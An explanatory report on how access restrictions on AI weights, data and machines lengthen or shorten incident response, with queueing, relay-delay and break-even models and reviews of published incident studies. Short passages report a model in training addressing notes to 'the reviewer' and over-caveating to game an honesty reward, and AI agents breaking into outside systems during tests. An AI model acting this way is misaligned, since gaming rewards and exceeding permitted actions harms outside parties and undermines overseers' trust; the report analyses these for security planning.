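# How restricting staff access affects incident response on sensitive AI compute systems

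## What is restricted, and how an incident is handled

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on data. A sensitive AI compute system consists of the machines, storage and software that train or serve a model whose weights, data or capabilities need protection. Developers limit which employees, contractors and automated accounts may log in to such a system, read what it holds or change how it runs, mainly to prevent theft, sabotage and breaches of privacy. These limits also apply to the engineers who repair the system when something goes wrong. How much the limits delay a repair depends on what has failed and which limit applies.

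### Training clusters and serving fleets

A training cluster is a set of processors, often many thousands, joined by a fast network so they can work on a single job. The processors exchange results at every step, so one failed chip or bad cable can stall the whole run. The training software therefore saves a checkpoint at intervals, which contains a copy of the weights and whatever else the software needs to resume. After a failure, engineers restart from the last good checkpoint.

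A serving fleet runs the finished model for users. It holds many copies of the weights, each on one machine or a small group of machines, and software distributes requests among them. One broken copy hardly matters, because engineers can remove it and let the others handle its requests. A bad software release is worse because it can reach every copy.

Several kinds of staff keep these systems running. Technicians replace hardware in the data centre. Infrastructure engineers manage storage, networks, scheduling and releases. Researchers are responsible for the training runs, and they are often the only ones who can tell whether an unusual training curve is harmless. Security staff watch for intruders, and a supplier's engineers may join when the fault is in a chip or a rented cloud service. A serious fault can require most of these people at once, and they rarely have the same permissions.

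### From alert to repair

Companies that run large computer systems keep some engineers on call, who must answer alerts at any hour for a shift or a week at a time. Monitoring software pages the engineer when, say, a training run stops making progress or users start to receive errors. The engineer checks whether the alarm is real and how much is affected, then looks for the quickest way to stop the harm, such as undoing the latest release, routing requests away from a broken machine, or pausing a run. The search for the cause often comes afterward, followed by the permanent repair.

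Time to detect is the interval from the start of a fault until someone recognises it. Time to mitigate is the interval from that recognition until the harm stops, which may happen before anyone knows the cause.

An incident can be a fault in a model's behavior rather than in the hardware. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post by the developer of the Claude models, describes one from February 2026. A model in reinforcement learning (training in which the model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks) had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding too many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had picked up the habit, changed the training tasks and resumed training. The symptoms were in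 the model's writing, so detecting them required people or software with permission to read it, and mitigating the problem required someone who could load an older copy of the weights.

It also depended on someone with the authority to discard three days of work. A decision right is the authority to order such a step, which is separate from the technical ability to carry it out. An engineer may be able to stop a run with one command and still need a research lead's approval first. The escalation route is the agreed path for getting a warning to someone with both the access and the authority.

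At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If those teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, restricting responders' access to the relevant records should cause more needless pauses rather than longer incidents, because responders who cannot open the records cannot rule out a breach. This is an inference from the rule, and OpenAI does not report how many pauses have occurred.

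### What a developer can close off

The weights are the most obvious thing to protect. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture to run the model without restrictions or monitoring. Ordinary repair work also involves the weights, because every checkpoint contains them. But an engineer can order a restart through a tool that never displays or copies them, and RAND points out that most uses of weights do not require free read access to all of them.

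Access to the weights is separate from control of the machines, which means the right to log in to a computer, stop a job, change a network rule or ship a release. Someone can in principle have these rights without being able to take the weights, but an administrator of a machine with weights in its memory can usually read them unless the developer has built something to prevent it. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular debugging software, give full access to the weights. A developer who restricts access to the weights will therefore often restrict access to the machines and the usual debugging tools as well.

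User data and logs include what people typed, what the model replied and the records the software keeps while handling requests. Privacy is the main reason to restrict them, but the first trace of a serving fault often appears in them.

Knowledge of a project is the hardest of the four to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend the work on weights to the techniques behind a model. Because these techniques are found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, the main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole. They expect the two strictest of their five levels to strain productivity more than they would for weights, because the restrictions affect more of daily work. They do not measure the effect on incident response, but one possible difficulty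 is that an engineer may have permission to log in to a stalled machine but not to learn what the job on it was supposed to do.

A developer can combine these limits in a partition, a part of the infrastructure that is closed off from the rest and has its own list of people allowed in.

### One engineer's request

Suppose a training run stalls overnight. The dashboard points to one machine, which holds part of the model's weights in memory, and the on-call engineer wants to log in to inspect a stuck process.

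A staff member with standing access holds the permission all the time, whether or not a task needs it. She can log in immediately when an incident occurs, but anyone who has stolen her credentials can also log in at any time.

With just-in-time access, an on-call engineer has no access until she requests it. She names the machine, the reason and a period, perhaps an hour, after which the permission expires. If software approves the request by checking that she is on the on-call list, this may take a minute, but if a manager must approve it, she has to wait for the manager to be woken.

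Multi-party authorisation means that a sensitive action needs the approval of at least one other person. An engineer who has found a wrong setting and written the correction cannot apply it until a second authorised engineer has reviewed it. At three in the morning, that second engineer may be asleep. But the review can also catch a tired engineer's mistake before it reaches a thousand machines.

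Emergency access, also called break-glass access, is a logged override. A responder declares an emergency, the software lets them in without the normal approval, security staff receive a notice, and someone reviews the responder's actions afterwards. This removes most of the wait. But an intruder could also use the override, so its safety depends on someone actually reading the logs.

Incident response is slowest when the person who knows the software best is not on the partition's access list and cannot be added, even on request. A colleague who is on the list has to type what she suggests and read back as much of the result as the rules allow. Each exchange takes time, and the colleague may leave out the one line she needs to find the answer because it means nothing to him.

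These arrangements can overlap. A company might use just-in-time access for logging in, multi-party authorisation for changes, and emergency access when either of the first two would hinder the response.

### Where the advice to shorten the list came from

The recommendation to cut the number of people with access to weights goes back to RAND's report. It defines five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. At Level 2, which should stop most opportunistic professionals, the people with access to sensitive assets still include the full relevant development team. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and there RAND puts numbers on the list:

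- 100 people at most may run code of their own choosing on the weights, through an interface that limits how much data comes out.
- 50 may work with the weights directly, on a network cut off from everything else.
- 20 may make copies.

At Level 3, nobody has standing access. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. Security staff must also review and approve sensitive actions before anyone can carry them out, and RAND says this "may introduce a significant delay".

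These restrictions leave little room for emergency access. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass two-person approval for security-relevant code, for example through a "force submit" feature. Level 5 adds a policy of irrecoverable keys, with no alternative way in. It also places security well above availability, so staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical production fault. RAND considered Level 5 out of reach in 2024, so its rules describe a direction more than any company's practice.

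The main reason to keep access lists short is that an adversary can bribe, deceive or threaten anyone on them. RAND observes that the adversary can hide its identity. A recruiter can pose as a customer with a product to try out, or as an activist who shares the employee's worries about AI. Extortion can begin with one small favour, which the adversary then threatens to expose. A shorter list leaves fewer people to approach and fewer accounts for an outsider to hijack. It may also protect employees, since an adversary has less reason to threaten someone who lacks access.

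That report is limited to theft of the weights, so it gives sabotage less attention. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came top for importance. Playbooks for incident response came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. Several of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, so the rankings are better read as informed opinion than as a neutral survey.

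The caps of 100, 50 and 20 probably deserve little weight. They come from a literature review and interviews with some thirty experts, who disagreed about how low the number should be. Some held that model weights cannot be secure unless it falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The study did not cover availability, so nobody was asked to balance the caps against the time it takes to repair a fault. The caps are a considered judgment about theft and are of little use for deciding how many responders a company can do without.

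RAND suggests better interfaces to reduce the productivity lost to access restrictions. One of its examples is a server that accepts any code from an authorised user but returns only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a 4-megabyte log file takes ten hours to extract. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly allowance of one gigabyte to use as they wish, which would let an engineer extract the same file at once. Both limits would make it slow to steal a one-terabyte model, but only the hourly limit would delay an engineer who needs the log during an incident. (She could also search the log on the server and extract only the lines she needs, provided she knows what to search for.) The isolated network also slows the response, because an engineer on call at home has to travel to the room that houses it. Nobody may bring electronic devices into that room.

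### What companies have announced

By the summer of 2026, two leading developers had said publicly that they were cutting back permanent permissions. Anthropic reported on 31 August that fewer human and software accounts now have standing access to the systems where it keeps model weights or customer data. This was part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April, most of which came before the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its newest model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and its use of autonomous agents had outgrown older methods of controlling access.

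Repair scripts run under automated accounts, so if a company removes an account that used to restart failed jobs overnight, a person has to get up and restart them. As part of the same programme, Anthropic also expanded its monitoring of individual machines to show unexpected behaviour as it happens, which should reduce the time to detect incidents. It did not publish response times or the number of accounts before or after the cut, so the net effect is unknown.

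OpenAI's announcement on 18 August was vaguer. OpenAI said it had reconfigured its research environment after the July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, partly to "reduce standing privileges", but did not say whether these belonged to staff or to software. It acknowledged that the new security standards as a whole brought great cost and delays to research. Those delays came from pausing workloads and moving them to better-protected environments, so they don't show how quickly anyone can now repair a fault.

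Restricting access can also save responders time. If a log shows an unexplained command, they can check 20 people with access faster than 2,000. A second person who reviews a repair can catch a mistake before it causes another incident. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about much else, but they overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-built security infrastructure helps a company respond to incidents. An assessment of any restriction should therefore consider which parts of an incident it lengthens and which it shortens.

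## A simple model of how access limits change response time

An access limit can add a minute or several hours to an incident, depending on which part of the response it affects, so this model divides the response into stages. The calculations below use illustrative round numbers, not measurements from an AI developer.

### Six stages of a response

Response time runs from the start of a fault until someone confirms that the harm has stopped:

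response time = detection + routing + authorisation + diagnosis + repair + verification

The time to detect is the length of the detection stage. The time to mitigate is the total length of the other five stages, excluding any time spent after the harm has stopped. Routing means finding someone with the necessary knowledge, access and authority to decide, and authorisation is the wait for permission. Different restrictions affect each stage.

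| Stage | Restrictions that can lengthen it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Limits on reading logs, user data or model outputs |
| Routing | Compartmentalised project knowledge; a short access list |
| Authorisation | Just-in-time access that needs a manager's approval; multi-party authorisation |
| Diagnosis | No direct login; limits on debugging tools; slow export of logs; work through an intermediary |
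| Repair | Multi-party authorisation for changes |
| Verification | Limits on reading outputs; permission that expires before the check |

The stages do not always follow in order. If undoing the latest release stops the harm, the time to mitigate does not include diagnosis, and a rule that slows diagnosis by two hours may do users no extra harm. If the first repair fails, the responders go back to diagnosis and may need fresh permission. Routing can also repeat, and each reassignment to another team adds time. Researchers have measured this effect in large sets of incident records.

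Public documents give a few hints about the first two stages at AI developers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic developer that runs AI coding agents internally. It reconstructs this developer from published safety frameworks, risk reports and similar material. The developer's safeguards include multi-party access, short sessions for privileged accounts and a network divided by sensitivity. Where the sources give a figure, a person reviews a suspicious interaction about 30 minutes after it ends, so the delay from the agent's first bad step is longer.

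On routing, Carlucci and colleagues found that the published frameworks mention a power to pause, restrict or reroute a model but don't name who holds it. They acknowledge that developers may well have named someone internally. But if the on-call engineer doesn't know who that is, she has to find out during the incident.

### Reaching someone on the list

Suppose each authorised expert has an illustrative probability of 0.3 of being reachable within 15 minutes, independently of the others. Each is then unreachable with probability 0.7. The chance that all n experts on the list are unreachable is 0.7 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of reaching at least one is:

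1 − 0.7^n

This gives a 66% chance of reaching at least one person on a list of 3 and a 99% chance on a list of 12. The engineer therefore fails to reach anyone about one time in three with the short list and about one time in seventy with the long one.

Multi-party authorisation makes a response less likely if the responder and the approver must both come from the same list. If each of the n people on the list has a 30% chance of answering, the chance of reaching at least two is 1 − 0.7^n − n × 0.3 × 0.7^(n−1), where the last term is the chance that exactly one person answers. For 3 people, the result is 22%. A company that both shortens its list and starts requiring a second person's approval therefore loses much more availability than it would from either change alone.

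The independence assumption fails when it matters most, because experts tend to be unreachable at the same times. People in one country sleep at the same hours and take the same public holidays, and everyone on a short list drawn from one team may be at the same conference. Suppose each expert is reachable with probability 0.55 during the 12 daytime hours and 0.05 during the other 12, which keeps the average at 0.3.

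| People on the list | Reach one, independent | Reach two, independent | Reach one, at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 22% | 14% |
| 6 | 88% | 58% | 26% |
| 12 | 99% | 91% | 46% |

Averaged over day and night, the chance of reaching someone on the 12-person list is now 73% instead of 99%. Lengthening the list is a poor remedy, because it would need 90 people to raise the chance to 99% at night, and RAND would let only 50 work directly with the weights at its Level 3.

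An on-call rota helps far more, because one engineer who has agreed to keep her phone on and answers 95% of the time is more useful at night than 12 colleagues who might happen to be awake. But a rota needs enough people to fill it. If a company wants two people on call at all times, each person on a list of 3 is on duty two weeks in every three, while each person on a list of 12 is on duty one week in six. The engineer on duty may also be the wrong one for the fault, and then the company again has to telephone people who are asleep.

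### Waiting for a busy responder

An authorised responder may be reachable immediately but busy with another request, so the number of people on the access list affects how long requests wait in a queue. Suppose, for illustration, that a partition receives 2 requests an hour, such as to inspect a machine or review a change, and that each occupies one responder for 30 minutes on average.

The Erlang C formula, which comes from the study of telephone traffic, gives the chance that a new request finds everyone busy. It assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, that many are short and a few are long, and that any responder can handle any request. With 2 responders the calculation runs as follows:

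1. The workload, a, is the arrival rate multiplied by the average handling time: 2 × 0.5 = 1. On average, one responder is busy.
2. With c responders, the weight of the situations in which everyone is busy is B = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a). Here that is (1/2) × 2/1 = 1.
3. The weight of the situations in which someone is free is S, the sum of a^k / k! for every k from 0 to c − 1. Here that is 1 + 1 = 2.
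4. The chance of having to wait is B / (S + B) = 1/3.
5. The mean wait is that chance multiplied by the handling time and divided by c − a: (1/3) × 30 / 1 = 10 minutes.

With 4 responders, B is (1/24) × 4/3 = 1/18 and S is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 = 8/3, so the chance of waiting falls to 1 in 49. The mean wait is (1/49) × 30 / 3 minutes, or about 12 seconds. With one responder, the workload equals all of her available time, and the queue grows without limit.

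The 10-minute mean wait with 2 responders is somewhat misleading, because two-thirds of requests don't wait at all and the rest wait 30 minutes on average.

A small team also copes badly with a surge. If requests rise from 2 to 3 an hour, the mean wait rises from 10 minutes to 39 minutes with 2 responders, and from 12 seconds to 54 seconds with 4. Surges in real incidents are probably worse, because one fault can set off many requests at once, while the formula assumes that requests arrive independently. If software handles routine requests in a minute each, a company can avoid most of the queue without adding anyone to the access list.

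### Working through an intermediary

Diagnosis is often the longest stage, and it slows the most when the expert is outside the partition. An intermediary is an authorised person who acts for the expert or relays commands and findings, as escorts do in some government clouds.

Suppose she needs to run 40 diagnostic commands and each takes 1 minute. Working directly, she finishes in 40 minutes. If relaying adds 3 minutes to each command, for dictating it, checking it and reading back the result, she needs 40 × (1 + 3) = 160 minutes. An incident that would have lasted 90 minutes now lasts 210 minutes.

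The cost depends on how many times the two people have to exchange something:

diagnosis time = commands × time per command + exchanges × relay delay

A scripted fix needs few exchanges. If the expert already knows which 40 commands to run, she can send them as one file, and the total is 40 + 3 = 43 minutes. Exploratory debugging needs more exchanges because each result determines the next command. For example, she might list the running processes and see that one is waiting on the network, so she checks that connection, which leads her to a particular switch.

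She needs fewer exchanges if she guesses which commands will come next and sends them in groups. Suppose she sends five at a time and, because some guesses are wasted, needs 60 commands instead of 40. The commands take 60 minutes to run and the 12 exchanges take 3 minutes each, for a total of 96 minutes instead of 160. However, running extra commands on a faulty machine has its own risks.

Relaying also makes the other stages slower. If permission to enter the partition lasts an hour, a diagnosis that grows from 40 minutes to 160 needs three grants instead of one. The intermediary is also busy for longer, so other people's requests wait longer. In the earlier example with 2 responders and 2 requests an hour, raising the average handling time from 30 minutes to 45 raises the mean wait from 10 minutes to 58. Adding up the delays from each restriction separately would miss this effect, because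 a queue gets disproportionately longer as its responders approach full use.

### Time that restrictions save

Access limits can also shorten the total response time. *Access control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2011) notes that wider access raises the risk of harm through carelessness as well as deliberate misuse. The paper uses this as a premise for a game-theoretic model and does not measure how many accidents a shorter access list prevents. The premise is still plausible, because someone without permission to change a network rule cannot change the wrong one by mistake. Limits also mean that fewer people can make their own changes during an incident while responders are trying to work out what the last change did.

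Clearer logs mainly shorten diagnosis, because responders have fewer people and fewer recent changes to check.

A simple example shows how large these savings would have to be to offset the delays. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year, of which 20 begin with an accidental change by a staff member and last three hours each. A new restriction prevents half of those 20, saving 30 hours. In the other 10, clearer logs help responders find the faulty change 90 minutes sooner, saving another 15 hours. But the restriction also lengthens each of the 90 remaining incidents by 30 minutes, adding 45 hours, which exactly cancels the savings.

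If only 10 of the 100 incidents begin with an accidental change, the company saves 22.5 hours and loses 47.5. A company can use its own records to calculate what share of its incidents staff cause by accident, and this is worth doing before debating the delay.

### Setting delay against the risk of theft

If a restriction still adds 30 minutes to the average incident after such time savings, whether the delay is acceptable depends on what the restriction prevents.

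Suppose it lowers the yearly chance of a $2 billion loss, such as the theft of a model's weights, by 0.5 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million a year. Suppose also that an hour of disruption costs $200,000, about what a company would pay to rent 50,000 processors at $4 an hour. All of these figures are illustrative. A delay of 30 minutes costs $100,000, so 100 delayed incidents a year cancel the benefit:

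break-even incidents = (reduction in yearly risk × loss) / (delay in hours × cost per hour)

The restriction does more good than harm only if there are fewer than 100 incidents a year. This threshold changes in proportion to each input, as the next table shows by varying one input at a time.

| Illustrative change | Break-even incidents a year |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Risk falls by 0.05 points instead of 0.5 | 10 |
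| Risk falls by 2 points | 400 |
| An hour of disruption costs $20,000 | 1,000 |
| An hour of disruption costs $2 million | 10 |
| The delay is 5 minutes | 600 |
| The delay is 2 hours, as in the relay example | 25 |

The reduction in risk is the least certain of these inputs, and experience does little to improve the estimate. A developer with a 1% yearly chance of a major theft has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 95% if the yearly chance is 0.5%, so ten years without a theft would do little to show which figure is right.

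The cost of an hour is easier to estimate but varies greatly between incidents, because a stalled research job costs far less than an outage that affects every customer. If the estimates of the risk reduction and the hourly cost could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the break-even point could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000 incidents a year. That range is too wide for a developer to base a decision on whether to have a restriction.

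The formula is more useful for comparing two ways of running the same restriction. If faster approval cuts the delay from 30 minutes to 5 without weakening the protection, the company can tolerate six times as many incidents, whatever the true risk of theft. The delay is also the input the company can most easily measure and change.

### Rare incidents in which delay is catastrophic

A constant cost of $200,000 per hour suits a stalled training run, which wastes about as much in its third hour as in its first. It suits incidents where the harm comes early less well. An intruder copying weights may finish in the first half hour, and an AI agent attacking another company's systems can do most of its damage before anyone approves a responder's login.

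Carlucci and colleagues treat such lateness as a hazard in its own right. One unsafe action they identify is ordering an AI system to stop only after it has produced harmful outputs. They attribute this to the organisation's decision procedure taking too long once the responsible person sees the need to act, or to the warning waiting in a queue or getting lost before it reaches that person. They also list as a hazard any operation that moves too fast for people to detect a problem and intervene. At an illustrative pace of one action every 10 seconds, an agent would take 180 actions during a 30-minute delay.

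The researchers give no probability or severity for these scenarios because developers don't publish the data. A language model proposed the scenarios, and the researchers present them as possibilities for a developer to check against its own systems. Their analysis therefore supports including such an incident in the calculation but doesn't indicate how often one happens.

Suppose that in one of every 1,000 incidents, a 30-minute delay turns a contained fault into a $1 billion loss. This adds an expected $1 million to the cost of each delayed incident, ten times the ordinary $100,000. The break-even point falls from 100 incidents a year to about 9. A company with 9 incidents a year would go more than a century, on average, before a catastrophic one, and until then the mean cost in its records would be $100,000.

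The same average delay can also come from very different distributions. A mean of 30 minutes over 100 incidents might be 30 minutes each time, or no delay in 95 cases and ten hours in the other 5. Stalled training runs lose the same total time either way, but the second pattern is much worse when someone needs to stop a dangerous run.

Value-at-risk, a standard measure of rare losses in finance, is the loss that a firm expects to exceed only with some small stated probability. A chapter in *Managing Information Risk and the Economics of Security* (Johnson, ed., 2008) converts security measures into this form so that managers can compare them with other business risks. A developer could likewise report the delay that it exceeds in one incident in a hundred. That figure would miss a one-in-a-thousand event, so the developer would also have to look for such events through exercises and scenario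 analysis.

The restriction's benefit of $10 million a year is also an average. In most years nothing would have happened without the restriction, but very occasionally the company would have lost $2 billion. A company that could not survive such a loss should value the protection at more than $10 million a year.

Some measures reduce the danger of delay without giving anyone more access. For example, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected breaches limits how long the harm can continue while people look for someone with permission to investigate. A stop control that works from outside the partition would do the same. Both make needless interruptions more likely, and those cost $200,000 an hour in the example above.

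### Giving access first and auditing afterwards

So far, the responder has had to wait for someone to approve her request before she could access the system. Zhao and Johnson (2010), in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, model a different arrangement for large firms with thousands of employees and data sources. An employee starts with a base level of access. When she needs more, she takes it without waiting for approval, and the firm may audit her decision later. They call raising one's own access "escalation", which is unrelated to escalating a warning.

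The game is between a firm and its employees. The firm wants employees to use information that creates value and wants to prevent misuse. Employees follow their own interests, so they may abuse wider access or pass up a useful opportunity because asking for access is too much trouble. The firm anticipates this behaviour when it sets the rules, which combine access controls, audits and incentives. Zhao and Johnson conclude that such a policy can limit both over-entitlement (more access than the work requires) and under-entitlement (too little access) while keeping the firm flexible.

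A single inequality, far simpler than their mathematics, conveys the incentive. An employee who expects to gain g from misuse, faces an audit with probability q and would suffer a penalty F if caught has no reason to abuse her access when

g < q × F

For example, if an employee would gain $20,000 from misuse and the firm audits one escalation in five, the penalty must exceed $100,000 to deter her. The firm can raise the audit rate q or the penalty F until the expected penalty exceeds the gain, and an honest employee gets access without waiting. In the six-stage breakdown, the authorisation stage nearly disappears because the firm checks the escalation after the incident.

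Strict minimum access often fails in practice, which is part of the case for this approach. According to Tuck's *A Longer Leash*, an article from Johnson's business school about the research, a 2008 study estimated that between half and nine in ten staff at one investment bank had too much access. Firms had found minimum access so restrictive that they often ignored or relaxed it. A developer that compares escalation with a perfectly enforced access list may therefore be comparing it with a system the developer does not have. Morales and Casey have begun to model a related problem, in which employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits of following a rule, and frequent or burdensome requirements use up their willingness to comply.

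This only partly fits AI systems. Tuck reports that the researchers advise against escalation for a firm's most sensitive information, and the inequality suggests why. If a foreign government offers an employee $10 million for a copy of the weights, then even if the company audits every escalation, the penalty must outweigh $10 million in her eyes to deter her. Dismissal may not be enough, and neither may prison if she expects to leave the country before the audit. An outsider using her stolen credentials has even less to fear, and in either case an audit cannot retrieve the weights.

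Much of what responders need is less dangerous than copying checkpoints. They may want to read a scheduler's log, see which jobs share a machine, or restart a job through a tool that never displays the weights. The company could let them escalate their access for these tasks without waiting and audit it later, while still requiring prior approval to copy checkpoints. It could also make any access they escalate to every week part of their base access, which would avoid repeated audits of the same harmless request.

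The arrangement relies on audits changing what people do. In *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, Vance, Lowry and Eggett surveyed people using varied scenarios and found that features that made them feel accountable, including awareness of logging and audits, substantially reduced their stated intentions to break access rules. Intentions are weaker evidence than conduct, and the survey concerned violations rather than emergencies. A responder who fears that an auditor will misjudge her may also hesitate to use access she legitimately needs, so the firm must state in advance which uses it will accept.

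## What large sets of incident records show

Several large companies have published counts of their own incidents, ranging from 156 serious faults on one Microsoft platform to about 55,000 training incidents at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. These records cover how companies assign incidents to the right team, approve changes and automate repairs. None measures the effect of access limits at an AI developer, so the records can only suggest how large that effect might be.

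None of these studies is a controlled experiment on access limits. Researchers could run one by breaking a test system in known ways, letting some engineers log in directly while others work through an intermediary, and timing both groups. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) injected faults into software that serves a large language model, but it tested automated diagnosis and did not vary who could log in. Diagnosis methods designed for ordinary web services gave promising results but had gaps where AI serving works differently, such as in its reliance on specialised hardware and shared memory.

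### Finding the right team

The largest study of how incident reports are routed between teams, *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019), covers 20 Microsoft services, including Office 365 and Skype. It analysed more than 30 gigabytes of incident reports involving over 20,000 teams. When on-call engineers at Microsoft can't find the cause quickly, they pass the report to the team they think is responsible, and that team may pass it on again. The share of reports that changed teams at least once ranged from 4% to 92% across the services, and was above 40% in five of them.

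Reports of serious incidents changed teams more often than reports of minor ones, except at the highest severity level. On average, 41% of reports at the second-highest level changed teams, compared with 15% at the lowest. The figure at the highest level was only 1.4%, perhaps because all the relevant teams work on the worst incidents from the start.

The study's best-known result is that reassignment increases triage time, the time from the report until the right team has it, by an average factor of 10.16. The factor ranges from 1.09 to 24.32 across the services. But these numbers probably contain no information about time. For every one of the 20 services, the factor is almost exactly 1 divided by the service's reassignment rate:

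| Reassignment rate | 1 / rate | Published factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11% | 24.33 | 24.32 |
| 8.02% | 12.47 | 12.48 |
| 18.77% | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| 51.5% | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 91.58% | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The most likely explanation is that the calculation counts triage time as zero when a report goes straight to the right team, then compares reassigned reports with the average of all reports. Suppose a share r of reports changes teams, and these reports take a mean time T to reach the right one. The average over all reports is then r × T, and the factor is T / (r × T) = 1/r, whether T is five minutes or five days. If this is what happened, the tenfold figure shows only that reassignment is uncommon at many of the services, so it can't be used to calculate delay.

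The reassignment rates are still useful, and a second study found a similar spread. *Continuous Incident Triage for Large-Scale Online Service Systems* (2019) reports rates between 5% and 68% for eight services, and describes triage as a long discussion in which engineers from several teams keep refining the assignment. Difficulty is the main confounder in any estimate of how much reassignment delays resolution, because a puzzling incident is more likely to go to the wrong team and would also take longer to solve if it went to the right one.

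Access limits could plausibly make incident routing worse, though neither study tests this. A team usually checks logs and recent changes to find out that an incident belongs to another team. If it can't open them, it may keep the report longer or guess where to send it.

A company should also be careful about which delays it blames on access restrictions. Jiang, Lu and colleagues, in *How to Mitigate the Incident?*, found that Microsoft developers spent about 36% of mitigation time looking for the right troubleshooting guide. Better search could save much of that time without giving anyone more access.

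### Incidents in AI services

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for its cloud customers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of thousands of Microsoft's generative AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 with an equal number from its other services.

| Measure | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
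| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among automated alerts | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 automatically detected incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Mean time to mitigate (in undisclosed units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Based on the paper's averages, the AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate. The paper also gives the ratio as 1.83, which doesn't match those averages. The gap persisted when the researchers compared incidents of the same severity, incidents detected the same way, and incidents with or without a troubleshooting guide.

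The main confounder is the age of the services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and new services tend to have less developed monitoring and staff who haven't seen many of their faults. The study did not record who had access to what, so it can't show whether permissions contributed to the gap.

Microsoft's data does help estimate how many incidents staff cause by accident, which matters in the simple model. Among the severe AI incidents, operation errors caused 12.7% and wrong settings another 13.1%, or about 26% together, and the researchers attribute both mostly to human mistakes. In the earlier worked example, a restriction broke even when accidents by staff started 20% of incidents and the restriction prevented half of them. Microsoft's figure is high enough to make savings on that scale conceivable, but many of these mistakes probably came from engineers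 who needed their access to do their jobs, so a shorter access list would not have prevented them.

The same records show how engineers ended the severe incidents:

| Method | Share of severe AI incidents |
|---|---|
| Improvised steps for the situation | 22.4% |
| The service recovered by itself | 19.7% |
| Undoing a recent change | 15.2% |
| Changing a setting | 13.0% |
| Adding capacity, restarting or rerouting | 12.1% |
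| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| Correcting the code | 7.6% |

Code bugs caused 21.5% of these incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by fixing code, because there was usually a faster way to stop the harm. An engineer can undo a release or restart a component through a restricted tool, but improvised fixes are harder to plan for. In one incident, a malicious user bypassed a limit on batch size. Engineers identified and blocked the user, turned on a check of the request headers and enforced a maximum. If reading requests, blocking accounts and changing live settings had each required a separate permission, the engineers could have had to wait for access three times.

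A later study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), covers a narrower set of faults in more detail. It examines all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that serves AI models. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that loads the weights and runs the model. Monitoring software detected about 74% of the incidents. About 28% needed a hotfix, an urgent change to the software. Engineers ended many of the others by rerouting traffic, moving work between machines or adding capacity.

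If a company built reviewed tools for those routine actions, requiring a second person to approve code would slow the response to only about three incidents in ten. This estimate is inferred from the mix of repairs, because Ranganathan and colleagues had no comparison group with different permissions. The 74% detection rate also can't be compared directly with the 62% in the earlier study to judge whether monitoring improved, because the two samples differ in severity and in the kinds of service they include. Zhuangbin Chen and colleagues (2020) reported that Microsoft detected 97% of incidents automatically across its services but often failed to detect critical ones immediately.

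### Approval from outside the team

The evidence most often used against approval rules comes from a survey by DORA, a research programme on software delivery. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, and sorted them into four performance groups by how often they release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they restore service after an incident, and how many changes fail. The lowest group typically took between a week and a month to restore service, while the highest took less than an hour.

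Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. DORA also looked for evidence that such approval reduces failed changes, as it is meant to, and found none.

The survey was taken at one time, so it cannot show that approval caused the poor performance. Poor performance could instead have led to the approvals, since DORA notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding them. Size could also explain the result, because organisations with more than 5,000 employees did worse and tend to have both heavy procedures and tangled software. A study that followed the same teams before and after a rule change could separate these explanations.

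Another problem is that the 2.6 figure combines the four measures that define a low performer. Outside approval worsens two of them almost by definition, because it delays changes and makes releases less frequent. The figure therefore does not show how much longer an incident lasts when someone outside the team has to approve the repair.

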